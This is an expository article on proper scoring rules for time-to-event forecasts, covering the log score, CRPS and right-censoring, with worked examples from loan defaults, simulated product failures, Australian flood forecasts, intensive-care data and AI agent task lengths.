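# Proper scoring rules for time-to-event forecasts, from finance to AI failures and milestones

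## Time-to-event forecasts and proper scoring rules

A time-to-event forecast is a probability distribution over the times at which an event could happen, rather than a single predicted date. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, list uses such as forecasting cancer patients' survival, tsunami arrivals, machine breakdowns, insurance claims and loan defaults.

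Banks make such forecasts routinely. Under IFRS 9, an international accounting standard, a lender must set money aside for expected losses on its loans, and once a loan's credit risk has risen significantly, the estimate must cover the rest of the loan's life. One default probability per loan is not enough for that. In *Approaches for modelling the term-structure of default risk under IFRS 9*, Botha and Verster (2025) explain how a lender can estimate one for every period of the loan with survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last. Researchers have also applied survival analysis to AI agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps and can fail at any of them. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) treats the length of a task as the time that an agent has to survive.

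Forecasters can produce distributions for when a borrower will default and for when an AI system will fail. The same scoring rule can grade both, because it needs only a forecast distribution and an observed time. The difficulties come from the data, because some events have not happened by the time of grading and some are so rare that good and bad forecasters are hard to tell apart.

### The distribution and its hazard

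T is the time from the day of the forecast to the event. The distribution function F(t) is the probability that the event happens by time t, and the survival function S(t) = 1 − F(t) is the probability that it has not happened by then. The density f(t) is the slope of F, so the probability that the event happens in a short interval of length d starting at t is about f(t) × d. A density is a probability per unit of time, so it can exceed 1.

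The hazard, h(t) = f(t) / S(t), is the rate at which the event occurs at time t, given that it has not occurred before. The hazard can be high where the density is low. For example, the density of human lifetimes is tiny at age 105 because few people live that long, but the hazard for those who do is very high. Each of these functions determines the others; for instance, S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the hazard integrated from 0 to t.

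If the hazard is a constant r, the result is the exponential distribution:

S(t) = exp(−rt), f(t) = r exp(−rt), with mean 1/r.

Two exponential forecasts will serve as a running example. Forecast A has a mean of 2 years, a rate of 0.5 per year, and a 39% probability that the event happens within the first year. Forecast B has a mean of 5 years, a rate of 0.2 per year, and a first-year probability of 18%. Because the hazard is constant, the expected remaining wait does not depend on how much time has already passed. If A is right and the event has not happened after three years, the expected remaining wait is still two years.

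Ord's rationale for a constant hazard in AI agents is that a long task may be a chain of equal short subtasks, all of which the agent must get right, each with the same independent chance of failure. An agent that gets through each one-minute step with probability 0.99 would then complete a 69-minute task about half the time and a 138-minute task about a quarter of the time. (The minutes here are those that a human would need for the task, not clock time.)

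Loan data are usually monthly and agents act in discrete steps, so the hazard is an ordinary probability. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, defines the hazard hₜ as the chance that an agent ends its episode at step t if it has not already done so. The probability of surviving through n steps is then the product (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ).

The exponential is convenient, but it may well be wrong for the case at hand. Ord concluded in 2026 that agents' hazard is probably not constant but declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that curves of success against task length cannot establish this, because a mixture of different constant hazards produces the same kind of curve. Suppose, for example, that half the loans in a pool follow forecast A and the other half follow forecast B. The pool's hazard starts at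 0.35 per year, midway between the two rates. The A loans default sooner, so B loans make up a growing share of those that remain, and by year five the pool's hazard has fallen to about 0.25, even though each loan's own hazard is constant.

### Events that have not happened yet

Observation often ends before the event happens. We then know only that the event time T is later than some time c, which statisticians call right-censoring. In the simplest form, the cut-off is fixed in advance. Taggart and colleagues describe a river forecasting system that looks 168 hours ahead. If the water has not passed the flood threshold by then, the flood time is known only as "later than 168 hours". *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* uses a cut-off at step 20.

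Observation can also end at an unpredictable time that differs between cases, as when a patient moves away mid-study. Scoring forecasts under this random censoring requires further assumptions about why observation ended, whereas a fixed cut-off requires only a modest change to the usual formulas.

Dropping the unfinished cases and grading only the rest gives misleading results. Suppose B is exactly right that the mean wait is 5 years, and the observer stops after one year. About 18% of the events will have occurred, at an average time of just under six months. An observer who looks only at those would conclude that B's forecast wait is far too long. The 82% of cases without an event provide most of the evidence in B's favour, so a sound method has to count them.

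### Why a score must be proper

A scoring rule is a formula L(F, t) that turns a forecast distribution F and an observed time t into a number. All scores here are losses, so lower is better. Suppose that the forecaster believes the true distribution to be G. The scoring rule is proper if

E[L(G, T)] ≤ E[L(F, T)] for every alternative F,

where E is the average over outcomes T drawn from G. In words, no other report has a better expected score than the forecaster's honest belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play, and McCarthy first stated the general condition clearly in 1956.

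Sensible-looking scores can fail this test. A good forecast gives high density to the time at which the event in fact occurs, so why not use −f(t) as the loss? This is the linear score. Suppose that the forecaster believes A, with its rate of 0.5, and considers reporting an exponential with some other rate r. The expected linear score works out at

−0.5r / (r + 0.5).

The honest report, r = 0.5, has an expected score of −0.25, where lower is better. Reporting a mean of one year, r = 1, improves the expected score to −0.33, and reporting a mean of about ten weeks, r = 5, improves it to −0.45. The expected score keeps improving as r grows, so a forecaster who expects to wait two years does best by reporting that the event is imminent.

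Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, explain that under the linear score, forecasters can raise their expected score by concentrating probability at the peak of the density they actually believe. An exponential density peaks at time zero, so forecasters who believe in one are rewarded for shifting probability toward the present. The linear score can also misrank honest forecasters. When Taggart and colleagues scored forecasts for 10,000 simulated product lifetimes, it ranked a forecaster who systematically predicted failure too early above one who had the same information and used it correctly.

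Using −ln f(t) as the loss fixes the formula. The same forecaster's expected loss for reporting rate r is then −ln r + 2r, which is smallest at r = 0.5, the honest report.

### The log score, the Brier score and the CRPS

If a forecast has density f and the event happens at time t, its log score is −ln f(t). The log score is strictly proper for forecasts that have a density, and choosing a model to minimise it is the same as maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting statistical models.

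The Brier score applies to yes-or-no questions. If the forecast probability is p and the outcome y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the score is (p − y)². A forecaster who believes the probability is q expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest at p = q, so the Brier score is also strictly proper. A time-to-event forecast gives a probability F(s) that the event happens by each possible deadline s, and a Brier score at one deadline tests the distribution only at that point. If the event comes at year 1, the answer to "within two years?" is yes, and forecast A, at 63%, scores 0.14, while B, at 33%, scores 0.45. The answer to "within six months?" is no, and B does better, with 0.01 against 0.05.

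The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, removes the choice of deadline by adding up the Brier scores for all of them:

CRPS(F, t) = ∫ (F(s) − 1{s ≥ t})² ds.

The symbol 1{s ≥ t} equals 1 once the event has happened and 0 before. The integral therefore has two parts. Before the event it accumulates F(s)², a charge for having expected the event too soon. After the event it accumulates S(s)², a charge for still expecting to wait. The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. It also has a second form, which looks quite different and always gives the same number:

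CRPS(F, t) = E|T − t| − ½ E|T − T′|.

Here T and T′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the actual date of the event. The second subtracts half the average distance between two draws. Without it, forecasters would do best to name a single date even when they were uncertain. For a single-date forecast, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error.

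The log score is local: it depends only on the density that the forecast gave to the time at which the event occurred. Waghmare and Ziegel show that, up to constants, it is the only smooth proper score with that property. The CRPS is sensitive to distance, so probability placed near the outcome improves the score more than probability placed far away. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) compares two forecasts of the number of goals in a football match that ends with two. Both give two goals a probability of 0.35, but one puts the rest on numbers close to two and the other puts a lot of it on numbers far from two. Their log scores are equal, but the second forecast has the worse CRPS.

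Researchers disagree about which behaviour is preferable. Gneiting and Raftery quote the statistician Bernardo, who argued that only the probability near the true value should count in judging a scientist's conclusions, and contrast his view with that of atmospheric scientists who want credit for a near miss. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, call the choice "ultimately subjective". Distance seems to matter for decisions that depend on timing. A lender who expected a default in March and saw it in April is better placed than one who expected it in ten years.

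The CRPS is in units of time, so a score of 0.43 years means about five months. The log score can't be read as a length of time, and its value depends on the time unit used. Switching from years to months adds ln 12, about 2.48, to every forecaster's log score but doesn't change the differences between forecasters, so only those differences are meaningful.

The log score has no upper limit. If a forecaster spreads probability evenly over the next two years and gives none to anything later, and the event comes at year three, the log score is infinite, and the forecaster's average stays infinite however good later forecasts are. The CRPS for the same forecast is 1.67 years. The organisers of the FluSight Challenge, an influenza forecasting contest, capped the penalty at 10 to avoid infinite scores, but Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*,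 point out that the capped score is no longer proper. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, find that the log score reacts more strongly to surprises than the CRPS for normal distributions, but not in every case. With exponential forecasts, both scores grow roughly linearly as the event gets later.

The other practical difference is how the two scores treat overconfidence. Bosse and colleagues note that the log score penalises a distribution that is too narrow far more severely than one that is too wide, while the CRPS treats both errors alike and rather leniently. For example, if A is true and the forecaster reports B, which is too wide and too late, the expected log score is 0.32 worse than for the honest report. If B is true and the forecaster reports A, which is too narrow and too early, it is 0.58 worse. The expected CRPS worsens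 by 0.64 years in both cases. Bosse and colleagues suggest that someone planning hospital beds might prefer the log score because too much caution is the less harmful mistake there.

### One event, two forecasts

Now let the event come at year 1. The log scores follow from the densities. For the CRPS of an exponential forecast, Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, give a closed formula, which for an event at time t rearranges to

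t + (2/r) exp(−rt) − 3/(2r).

| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 years | 5 years |
| Rate r | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Density at year 1 | 0.303 | 0.164 |
| Log score | 1.19 | 1.81 |
| CRPS | 0.43 years | 1.69 years |

A scores better on both. Most of each forecast's CRPS comes from the time after the event (0.37 of A's 0.43 years and 1.68 of B's 1.69). Neither forecaster expected the event much too soon, and B scored worse because it gave an 82% chance to a wait of more than a year.

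A has the lower log score whenever the event comes before about year 3.05, which would happen 46% of the time even if B were exactly right. A single early event is therefore only weak evidence against B and doesn't show that A is the better forecast. Comparing forecasters requires averaging their scores over many cases. Propriety also concerns average scores, so a worse forecast can still get a better score in a single case by luck.

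The averages must cover the same cases, as Gneiting and Raftery stress, because some things are harder to predict than others. Even a perfect forecaster has an expected CRPS of 1 year for events that follow A and 2.5 years for events that follow B. For the same reason, slow events tend to dominate the average CRPS over a mixed set.

Even with unlimited data, two proper scores can rank the same two imperfect forecasters differently. Waghmare and Ziegel see no way to avoid this and conclude that the choice of score has to fit the use. They also report that for any distribution there is another with different tail behavior but almost the same expected score. Average scores therefore cannot show that a forecaster has the extremes right, which matters for very late or very rare events.

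The number of cases needed depends on how far apart the forecasts are. If A is true, its advantage in log score averages 0.32 per case with a standard deviation of 0.6, so about 15 independent cases would put the average advantage two standard errors above zero. If B is true, it would take about 27 cases for B's advantage to reach the same threshold. Those are small numbers for a lender, but the means of A and B differ by a factor of 2.5, and forecasts that are closer together need far more cases.

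## Simulated product failures scored at a fixed cut-off

With real data, nobody knows for certain which forecaster is best, so it is hard to tell whether a scoring method ranks the right one first. Taggart and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating 10,000 product lifetimes. This is the simulation in which the linear score ranked the wrong forecaster first. Each lifetime is the sum of three independent random parts that last 3, 2 and 1 months on average. Five invented forecasters each issue a distribution for every product's lifetime.

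Lucy knows only how lifetimes vary across all products, so she issues the same forecast every time. Muli also knows how long the first part of each product's life will last. Hannah knows the lengths of the first two parts and correctly treats the third and last part as exponential with a mean of one month. Penny and Omar also know the first two lengths but use the wrong mean for the third. Penny, the pessimist, uses half a month, and Omar, the optimist, uses three months.

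Hannah should come first, because nobody has more information and she uses hers correctly. Muli should beat Lucy, because both use their information correctly and he has more of it. If the grader waits until every product has failed, the CRPS produces both of these rankings. Hannah averages 0.50 months, Penny 0.58, Muli 0.95, Omar 1.00 and Lucy 1.37. The design doesn't determine how Penny and Omar should rank against Muli and Lucy.

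### Grading only the failures seen so far

Now suppose the grader can't wait and scores the forecasts at month 4, when about 21% of the products have failed, applying the CRPS to those failures and leaving the rest for later. Penny, the pessimist, then beats Hannah, the ideal forecaster, with an average of 0.237 against 0.315. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the difference isn't due to chance.

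In most products that fail by month 4, every part lasted only a short time. The third part lasts one month on average across all products, but only about half a month among these early failures. Penny always forecasts half a month, which is too short for products overall but happens to match the ones selected by the cut-off.

Penny isn't even exploiting the selection fully. Take a product whose first two parts add up to three months. Hannah gives it a 63% chance of failing by month 4, and Penny gives it 86%. If it survives past month 4, nobody grades either forecast, so a forecaster loses nothing by putting the chance at 100%. With a cut-off at c, the best strategy is to take the density one really believes in, delete everything after c and scale up the rest until it sums to one:

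f(t) / F(c) for t up to c, and zero afterwards.

When only events before the cut-off are graded, forecasters do best by forecasting as if the event were certain to come before it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the general result. If a grader multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score is the true density multiplied by that weight and rescaled. Grading only early events means using a weight of 1 before the cut-off and 0 after it.

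The effect can be large. Suppose forecast B from the running example, with its mean of 5 years, is exactly right, and the grader averages log scores over only the events that come within two years. B averages 1.80, and A, with its mean of 2 years, averages 1.16. A forecaster who believes B but reports that the event is certain to come within two years averages 0.69, the best of the three.

Lerch and colleagues show the same problem with extreme outcomes instead of early ones. One simulated forecaster issues ideal forecasts, and another adds a large constant to them. Over all cases the biased forecaster has the worse CRPS, 2.05 against 0.46, but on the highest 5% of outcomes it scores better, 0.79 against 0.96. The reversal disappears when the ideal forecaster's information nearly determines the outcome, so selective grading is most dangerous for events that are hard to predict.

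### Censoring the forecast as well as the outcome

The remedy is to treat the forecast in the same way as the data. At a cut-off c, the grader sees min(T, c), the smaller of the event time and the cut-off. The matching forecast keeps F(s) for every s before c and moves all the remaining probability, S(c), to the single point c. Call this the censored forecast, F_c. The grader then applies an ordinary strictly proper score L to the pair:

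L(F_c, min(t, c)).

If the true distribution of T is G, then the true distribution of min(T, c) is G_c. The grader fully observes min(T, c) and scores F_c as a forecast of it. Because L is strictly proper, the expected score is lowest exactly when F_c = G_c, which means that F and G agree at every time before c. Honest reporting therefore gives the best expected score, and any report that differs from G before the cut-off does worse.

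Taggart and colleagues took this from a more general theorem. In *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2025), de Punder, Diks and colleagues prove that the same procedure works for any region of outcomes a grader wants to focus on, such as large financial losses. They call the resulting scores localized.

They also explain why conditioning is weaker than censoring. Conditioning rescales each forecast to the period before the cut-off and scores only the events that occur there. That removes the reward for false certainty, but it discards the forecast probability that the event comes before the cut-off. If one forecaster gives a 10% chance of failure within the year and another gives 90%, and both spread it evenly over the months, conditioning makes their forecasts identical, while censoring preserves the difference. De Punder and colleagues also prove that, for choosing between two fully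 specified forecasts within the region, a test based on the censored log score has the best possible chance of detecting the better one at a given rate of false alarms.

Applied to the log score, the procedure gives the censored log score:

−ln f(t) if the event comes at a time t before c, and −ln S(c) if it has not come by c.

Applied to the CRPS, it gives the threshold-weighted CRPS:

∫₀ᶜ (F(s) − 1{s ≥ t})² ds.

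This is the usual integral of Brier scores, stopped at the cut-off c. The censored forecast and the censored outcome both equal 1 from c onwards, so later deadlines add nothing to the score. For a case with no event by c, the score is just the penalty for expecting the event too soon, ∫₀ᶜ F(s)² ds. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, stress that placing the leftover probability at c only encodes "later than c" and doesn't mean the event happened then.

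The integral has to stop at c for every case. The survival-CRPS, an earlier proposal, stops it there only for unfinished cases, and Taggart and colleagues found that it also ranks Penny ahead of Hannah.

### Forecasts A and B at two years

Suppose the grader of A and B sets a cut-off at 2 years and no event has occurred by then. A gave this outcome a probability of exp(−1), or 37%, and B gave it exp(−0.4), or 67%. The censored log scores are the negative logarithms of these probabilities. The table also gives the scores for an event at year 1, with the same cut-off.

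| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| No event by year 2: censored log score | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| No event by year 2: threshold-weighted CRPS | 0.34 years | 0.08 years |
| Event at year 1: censored log score | 1.19 | 1.81 |
| Event at year 1: threshold-weighted CRPS | 0.29 years | 0.56 years |

Two quiet years favour B, though not by much. They are about 1.8 times as likely under B as under A.

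A still scores better on the early event. Both log scores are the same as without a cut-off, but the gap in CRPS has shrunk from 1.26 years to 0.27. Most of B's CRPS penalty came from the probability it gave to waits beyond year 2, which the integral no longer covers.

Stopping early also reduces the evidence from each case. When one of two exponential forecasts is true, its expected advantage in log score is proportional to the share of events observed. If B is true, only 33% of events occur within two years, so its expected advantage falls from 0.58 to 0.19 per case. With a two-year cut-off, the true forecast needs about 40 cases to lead by two standard errors, whichever forecast is true, compared with about 15 for A and 27 for B without a cut-off. However, the grader has an answer after two years instead of waiting for the slowest case.

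### The corrected rankings

Taggart and colleagues scored their five forecasters with cut-offs at 6 months, when about 55% of the products have failed, and at 12 months, when about 98% have. All scores are averages over the 10,000 products.

| | CRPS, failures by month 4 only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, 6 months | Threshold-weighted CRPS, 12 months | Censored log score, 6 months | Censored log score, 12 months |
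|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hannah | 0.315 | 0.232 | 0.479 | 0.546 | 0.969 |
| Penny | 0.237 | 0.275 | 0.558 | 0.711 | 1.260 |
| Omar | 1.127 | 0.380 | 0.943 | 0.786 | 1.397 |
| Muli | 0.841 | 0.440 | 0.920 | 1.140 | 1.827 |
| Lucy | 1.749 | 0.627 | 1.339 | 1.475 | 2.243 |

Both scores now put Hannah first and Muli ahead of Lucy at both cut-offs.

Muli and Omar are harder to rank. On the threshold-weighted CRPS, Omar does better with a 6-month cut-off and Muli with a 12-month one. Omar knows more than Muli because he can tell which products are near the end of their second part, and this helps him most with early failures. But he always expects the third part to last too long, and at later deadlines that error outweighs his extra knowledge. When Taggart and colleagues plotted the Brier score at each deadline, Omar did better up to about 6.5 months and Muli beyond 7. Omar's forecasts are therefore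 better for deciding whether to replace a part within six months, and Muli's are better for planning a year ahead. Omar has the better censored log score at both cut-offs, so the ranking depends on the choice of score as well as the cut-off.

Hannah has the best score throughout. A cut-off can change the order of two imperfect forecasters, but it can't give either of them a better expected score than a forecaster who uses the same information correctly.

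### Later dates, medians and means

Both scores depend on a forecaster's probabilities for the time after the cut-off only through their total. With a cut-off at year 2, a forecaster who agrees with B for the first two years and then puts all the remaining 67% on the following week gets the same scores as B, whatever happens. In Jonkers and colleagues' formal version of this point, strict propriety covers only the part of the distribution that the censored data can reveal. A good score at two years is therefore no evidence about a forecaster's ten-year probabilities, unless there is a separate reason to think that accuracy at the two horizons is related.

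Many forecasters publish a single summary date instead of a distribution, and the choice of summary matters when scoring at a cut-off. A quantile is the time by which the event has a given probability of having happened; the median is the 50% quantile. Taggart and colleagues prove that a grader can score quantiles at a cut-off c by replacing any forecast or outcome later than c with c, then applying the usual quantile score. For the median, that score is proportional to the absolute error. The method works because censoring a distribution at c doesn't change its quantiles before c.

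Scoring at a fixed cut-off can lose a lot of information. With a cut-off at 6 months, Lucy's and Muli's 90% quantiles are both at or beyond the cut-off for about 97% of products, so the grader has to treat them as equal. The simulation needed 500,000 products instead of 10,000 to show a statistically significant advantage for Muli.

Means can't be graded this way. Suppose two forecasters both give a 90% chance that a machine fails exactly six months from now. If it doesn't, the first expects it to fail at year 3 and the second at year 10. Their mean forecasts are 0.75 and 1.45 years. With a cut-off at year 2, both forecasts imply the same data, with a 90% chance of a failure at six months and a 10% chance of no failure by the cut-off. A score that made 0.75 the best report for the first forecaster would also make it the best report for the second, so no scoring rule can reward both for honesty.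 Taggart and colleagues prove that this holds for means in general. A forecaster who expects to be graded before all the events have happened should therefore report a median or, better, several quantiles, rather than an expected date.

### Events that may never happen

Some products never fail while anyone owns them, and some rivers never reach a given height. A forecast can allow for this by letting F(t) level off below 1 and assigning the remaining probability to "never". The ordinary CRPS can't handle such a forecast, because if the event happens, the penalty S(s)² for still expecting to wait levels off above zero and its integral is infinite.

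A finite cut-off c removes the difficulty, because an event that never happens also hasn't happened by c. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of never and otherwise agrees with A. The probability of no event by year 2 is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.37, or about 56%. If no event occurs by then, the censored log score is 0.58 and the threshold-weighted CRPS is 0.16 years, between the scores of A and B. If the event occurs at year 1, the log score is 1.55 instead of A's 1.19, because the forecaster gave 30% of the probability to never.

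The grader scores "never" and "some time after the cut-off" the same way, so a forecaster who moved that 30% to year 3 would get the same scores.

*When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues, 2022) warns that the censored log score can stop being proper when some individuals never have the event or when follow-up is finite. The paper assumes random censoring times with a smooth distribution. With a fixed cut-off c, the score stays proper as long as the average includes −ln S(c) for every unfinished case. Each case then has a complete outcome, either a time before c or "later than c", and the censored log score is the ordinary log score for that outcome.

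### Different cut-offs for different forecasts

So far every forecast has had the same time to run. In practice, forecasts issued on different dates often share one closing date, so the older ones have run longer. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2019) studies customers of the music service KKBox, where the event is a customer's cancellation. The data end on 29 January 2017, so the cut-off is one year for a customer who joined a year before that date and one month for a customer who joined a month before.

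Such differences don't make the average score improper, because each customer's score is proper at that customer's own cut-off and an average of proper scores is proper. However, the cut-off must not depend on what happens after the forecast. De Punder and colleagues likewise allow the region of interest to change between forecast dates, provided that it is determined by the information available on each date.

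The rule is easy to break by accident. Suppose a customer joined one month before the closing date and cancelled after two weeks. This customer's six-month outcome is already known, but the outcomes of customers who joined the same day and stayed are not. Counting the early leaver and leaving out the others would again mean scoring only the resolved cases. Kvamme and Borgan show that the best strategy would then be to forecast that every customer leaves as soon as the data end. In their simulations, neural networks trained only on resolved cases learned to do roughly this when they could work out each case's cut-off, and they scored better than the true distribution when the unresolved cases were dropped.

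Their solution, the administrative Brier score, includes a customer at a given deadline only if that customer's own cut-off falls on or after the deadline, whether or not the customer has left. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) similarly recommend testing AI systems only on past questions for which every possible answer could have been checked by the grading date.

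A longer cut-off means a longer integral, so the oldest forecasts tend to count most in an average of threshold-weighted CRPS values. Comparing forecasters on the same cases keeps the comparison fair, but we may learn little about recent forecasts from the average.

### Flood forecasts on an Australian river

Taggart and colleagues also applied the threshold-weighted CRPS to two flood forecasting systems at their employer, the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. Both predict river heights at eight places in the Nepean–Hawkesbury catchment, near Sydney, for the next 168 hours. System A runs one rainfall forecast from each of 12 weather models through a river model. System B runs 32 rainfall forecasts through the same river model. The forecast probability F(s) is the share of runs in which the water has passed a flood level by hour s.

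The comparison covers 665 issue times between May 2024 and July 2025. At over 81% of them, the river did not reach even the minor flood level within the 168 hours. The forecasts had gaps of their own: in more than 87% of cases, at least one of A's runs never reached that level, so A's full distribution of flood times was unknown. Neither gap prevents scoring, because the threshold-weighted CRPS needs F(s) only up to hour 168. For example, if 3 of 12 runs cross the flood level at hour 100, the others never do, and no flood comes, the false alarm costs 68 × 0.25², or 4.25 hours. If no run crosses it and the flood comes at hour 100, the score is 68 hours. (The bureau's calculation also corrects for the small number of runs.)

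| Flood level | System A | System B | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 3.29 hours | 3.74 hours | 0.031 |
| Moderate | 0.62 hours | 0.82 hours | 0.020 |
| Major | 0.001 hours | 0.009 hours | 0.008 |

System A did better at every level. The 3.29-hour average includes many weeks in which both systems correctly forecast no flood and scored close to zero, so it isn't the typical error in the timing of a flood. The averages for major floods are so small that a handful of forecasts could account for the whole difference.

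The p-values allow for the similarity of forecasts issued close together, and Taggart and colleagues averaged the scores over the eight places before testing because a flood at one often means a flood at the next. But the tests are one-sided, checking only whether A is better than B. A two-sided test at the minor level would give about 0.06, which is suggestive but above the usual threshold of 0.05. When they scored only the middle half of each forecast distribution, from the 25% to the 75% quantile, A was still ahead at the minor level, with a score of 3.77 hours against 4.01, but the p-value was 0.171. The 665 issue times covered few floods, and the evidence that A is better than B is moderate at best.

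## Hospital patients whose follow-up ends at different times

In the flood example, observation always stopped after 168 hours. In intensive care, the censoring time is random, because observation ends when doctors discharge a patient or the patient dies. Jonkers and colleagues work through an intensive care example in which the event is acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function.

Doctors recognise the injury by a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, or by a fall in urine output. At each prediction time, the forecaster gives a joint distribution for the times remaining until the two signs appear. The inputs are the patient's demographics, baseline kidney function, time already spent in intensive care and measurements from the past 72 hours. The data come from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified hospital records.

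MIMIC-IV records when every patient left, including those who had already developed a kidney injury. Graders can therefore use each patient's exit time as the cut-off and apply the scores for fixed cut-offs. But many studies stop following a patient once the event happens. If it happens on day 3, graders know only that the patient would have stayed for at least three days, so they don't know where to stop the CRPS integral.

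In both situations the scores rely on independent censoring, which means that among patients with the same known covariates, those who leave on a given day have the same future risk as those who stay. *Position* (Lillelund, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cancer study in which tumour grade affects both survival and the chance of dropping out. Dropping out is then related to survival across the whole study, but censoring is still independent if the two are unrelated among patients with the same tumour grade.

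### A false forecast that beats the truth

Avati and colleagues proposed the survival-CRPS for data in which some exit times are missing. Let z be the time at which observation ended, whether through the event or an exit. The score is

∫₀ᶻ F(s)² ds, plus ∫_z^∞ S(s)² ds if the event happened at z.

The score includes the second integral, which runs to infinity, only for patients with an observed event. In the simulation of product failures, the pessimist Penny did better on this score than the ideal forecaster.

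Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, show that it can also fail under random censoring. In their simulated example, the true distribution scores 3.88 and a false one 1.65. Exponential times reproduce these numbers closely and allow an exact calculation. Suppose that the event has a rate of 1/100 per day and that patients leave, independently of it, at a rate of 1/10 per day. The mean time to the event is 100 days, but observation lasts only nine days on average, and just 9% of patients have the event before they leave. The expected survival-CRPS of an exponential forecast with rate r is

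1/0.11 − 2/(0.11 + r) + 1/(0.11 + 2r) + 0.01 / [2r(0.11 + 2r)].

The true rate, r = 0.01, gives an expected score of 3.96 days. A false forecast with r = 0.04, which puts the mean at 25 days instead of 100, gives 1.68 days. The exponential forecast with the best expected score has a mean of about 29 days.

By the day-20 deadline, for example, about 8% of patients have had an observed event, 11% are still under observation without one, and 81% have left. At this deadline the score adds S(20)² for each patient in the 8% and F(20)² for each in the 11%, and ignores the rest. The best report is therefore 8/(8 + 11), or about 42%, although the true probability of an event by day 20 is 18%. The best report is too high because patients who have had the event count at every later deadline, while patients without an event stop counting when they leave, and most have left by day 20.

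### Weighting by the chance of still being observed

The repair is to let patients with an event drop out of the calculation at the same rate as the others. Let G(s) be the probability that a patient would stay under observation beyond time s if the event did not intervene. In the example, G(s) = exp(−s/10). A patient whose event came at z would still have been under observation at a later time s with probability G(s)/G(z), so the repaired score uses that ratio as a weight:

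∫₀ᶻ F(s)² ds, plus ∫_z^∞ [G(s)/G(z)] S(s)² ds if the event happened at z.

Jonkers and colleagues derive this formula by averaging the patient's score over every exit time that could have followed the event. At day 20, the weights reduce the 8% of patients with an observed event to an effective 2.5%, so the best report becomes 2.5/(2.5 + 11), the true 18%.

For a single patient who has the event on day 10, the penalty for still expecting to wait falls from 41 days to 7 under the true forecast and from 5.6 days to 2.5 under the false one. The factor 2r in the last term of the expected score formula becomes 0.1 + 2r.

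| Expected score | True forecast, mean 100 days | False forecast, mean 25 days |
|---|---|---|
| Survival-CRPS | 3.96 days | 1.68 days |
| Repaired CRPS | 0.76 days | 1.31 days |
| Censored log score | 0.51 | 0.66 |

Graf and colleagues had already used a similar idea for the Brier score in 1999. Their method, inverse-probability weighting, scales up the patients who remain so that they also represent those who have left. At a deadline τ, a patient contributes

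- S(τ)²/G(t) if the event came at a time t up to τ
- F(τ)²/G(τ) if the patient is still under observation after τ without an event
- nothing if the patient left earlier without an event.

In the example, only 13.5% of patients would stay past day 20 if there were no events, so each one still there counts as 7.4 patients. A patient whose event came on day 10 counts as 2.7. If the weights are right, the expected score is the same as if nobody had left early.

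Jonkers and colleagues show that multiplying this weighted Brier score by G(τ) and adding it up over all deadlines gives the repaired CRPS. Both scores are proper when G is right. On day 50, each remaining patient counts as 148 patients in the weighted Brier score, so a handful can determine the result, but the repaired CRPS gives such late deadlines very little weight. Zobolas and colleagues recommend stopping the integral of the weighted Brier score at around the 80th or 90th percentile of observed follow-up times, and using at least 50 to 100 patients.

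Graders seldom know G, so they usually estimate it with the Kaplan–Meier method, the standard way to estimate a survival function from censored data, treating exits as the events. A single curve for all patients gives the wrong weights if some kinds of patient tend to leave sooner than others. Rindt and colleagues built an example in which this gives a false distribution a better Brier score (0.204) than the true one (0.220). Estimating a separate G for each kind of patient would solve the problem, but the grader would then need some way to choose a good model of exits before judging models of events.

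In practice, the choice of weights may matter less than these examples suggest. *Benchmark results analysis* (2024) compares the integrated form of Graf's score with a reweighted version on 26 real data sets. The two had an average correlation of about 0.97 and typically differed by 0.007. Even with such a high correlation, they could rank forecasts with similar scores in a different order.

### The censored log score and the dispute about it

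The censored log score does not require an estimate of G. If the event is observed at time t, the score is −ln f(t), regardless of when the patient would otherwise have left. If the patient leaves at time c without an event, the score is −ln S(c), which depends only on the forecast and the recorded exit time.

Rindt and colleagues prove that the right-censored log-likelihood is a proper score under independent censoring. If follow-up ends at a fixed time c, the true distribution's expected advantage over any other forecast is the sum of two parts, one for the probability that the event happens by c and one for its timing if it does. Neither part can be negative. Since this holds for every c, it also holds on average when follow-up ends at different times.

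In earlier versions of their paper, Zobolas, Sonabend and their co-authors instead called the censored log score improper under a "marginal" definition of propriety, although they found no violations in simulation. Rindt and colleagues require the true distribution to have the best expected score for each kind of patient separately, and they assume that event and exit times are independent among patients of the same kind. The marginal definition averages the score over all patients and assumes that the two times are independent in the whole population.

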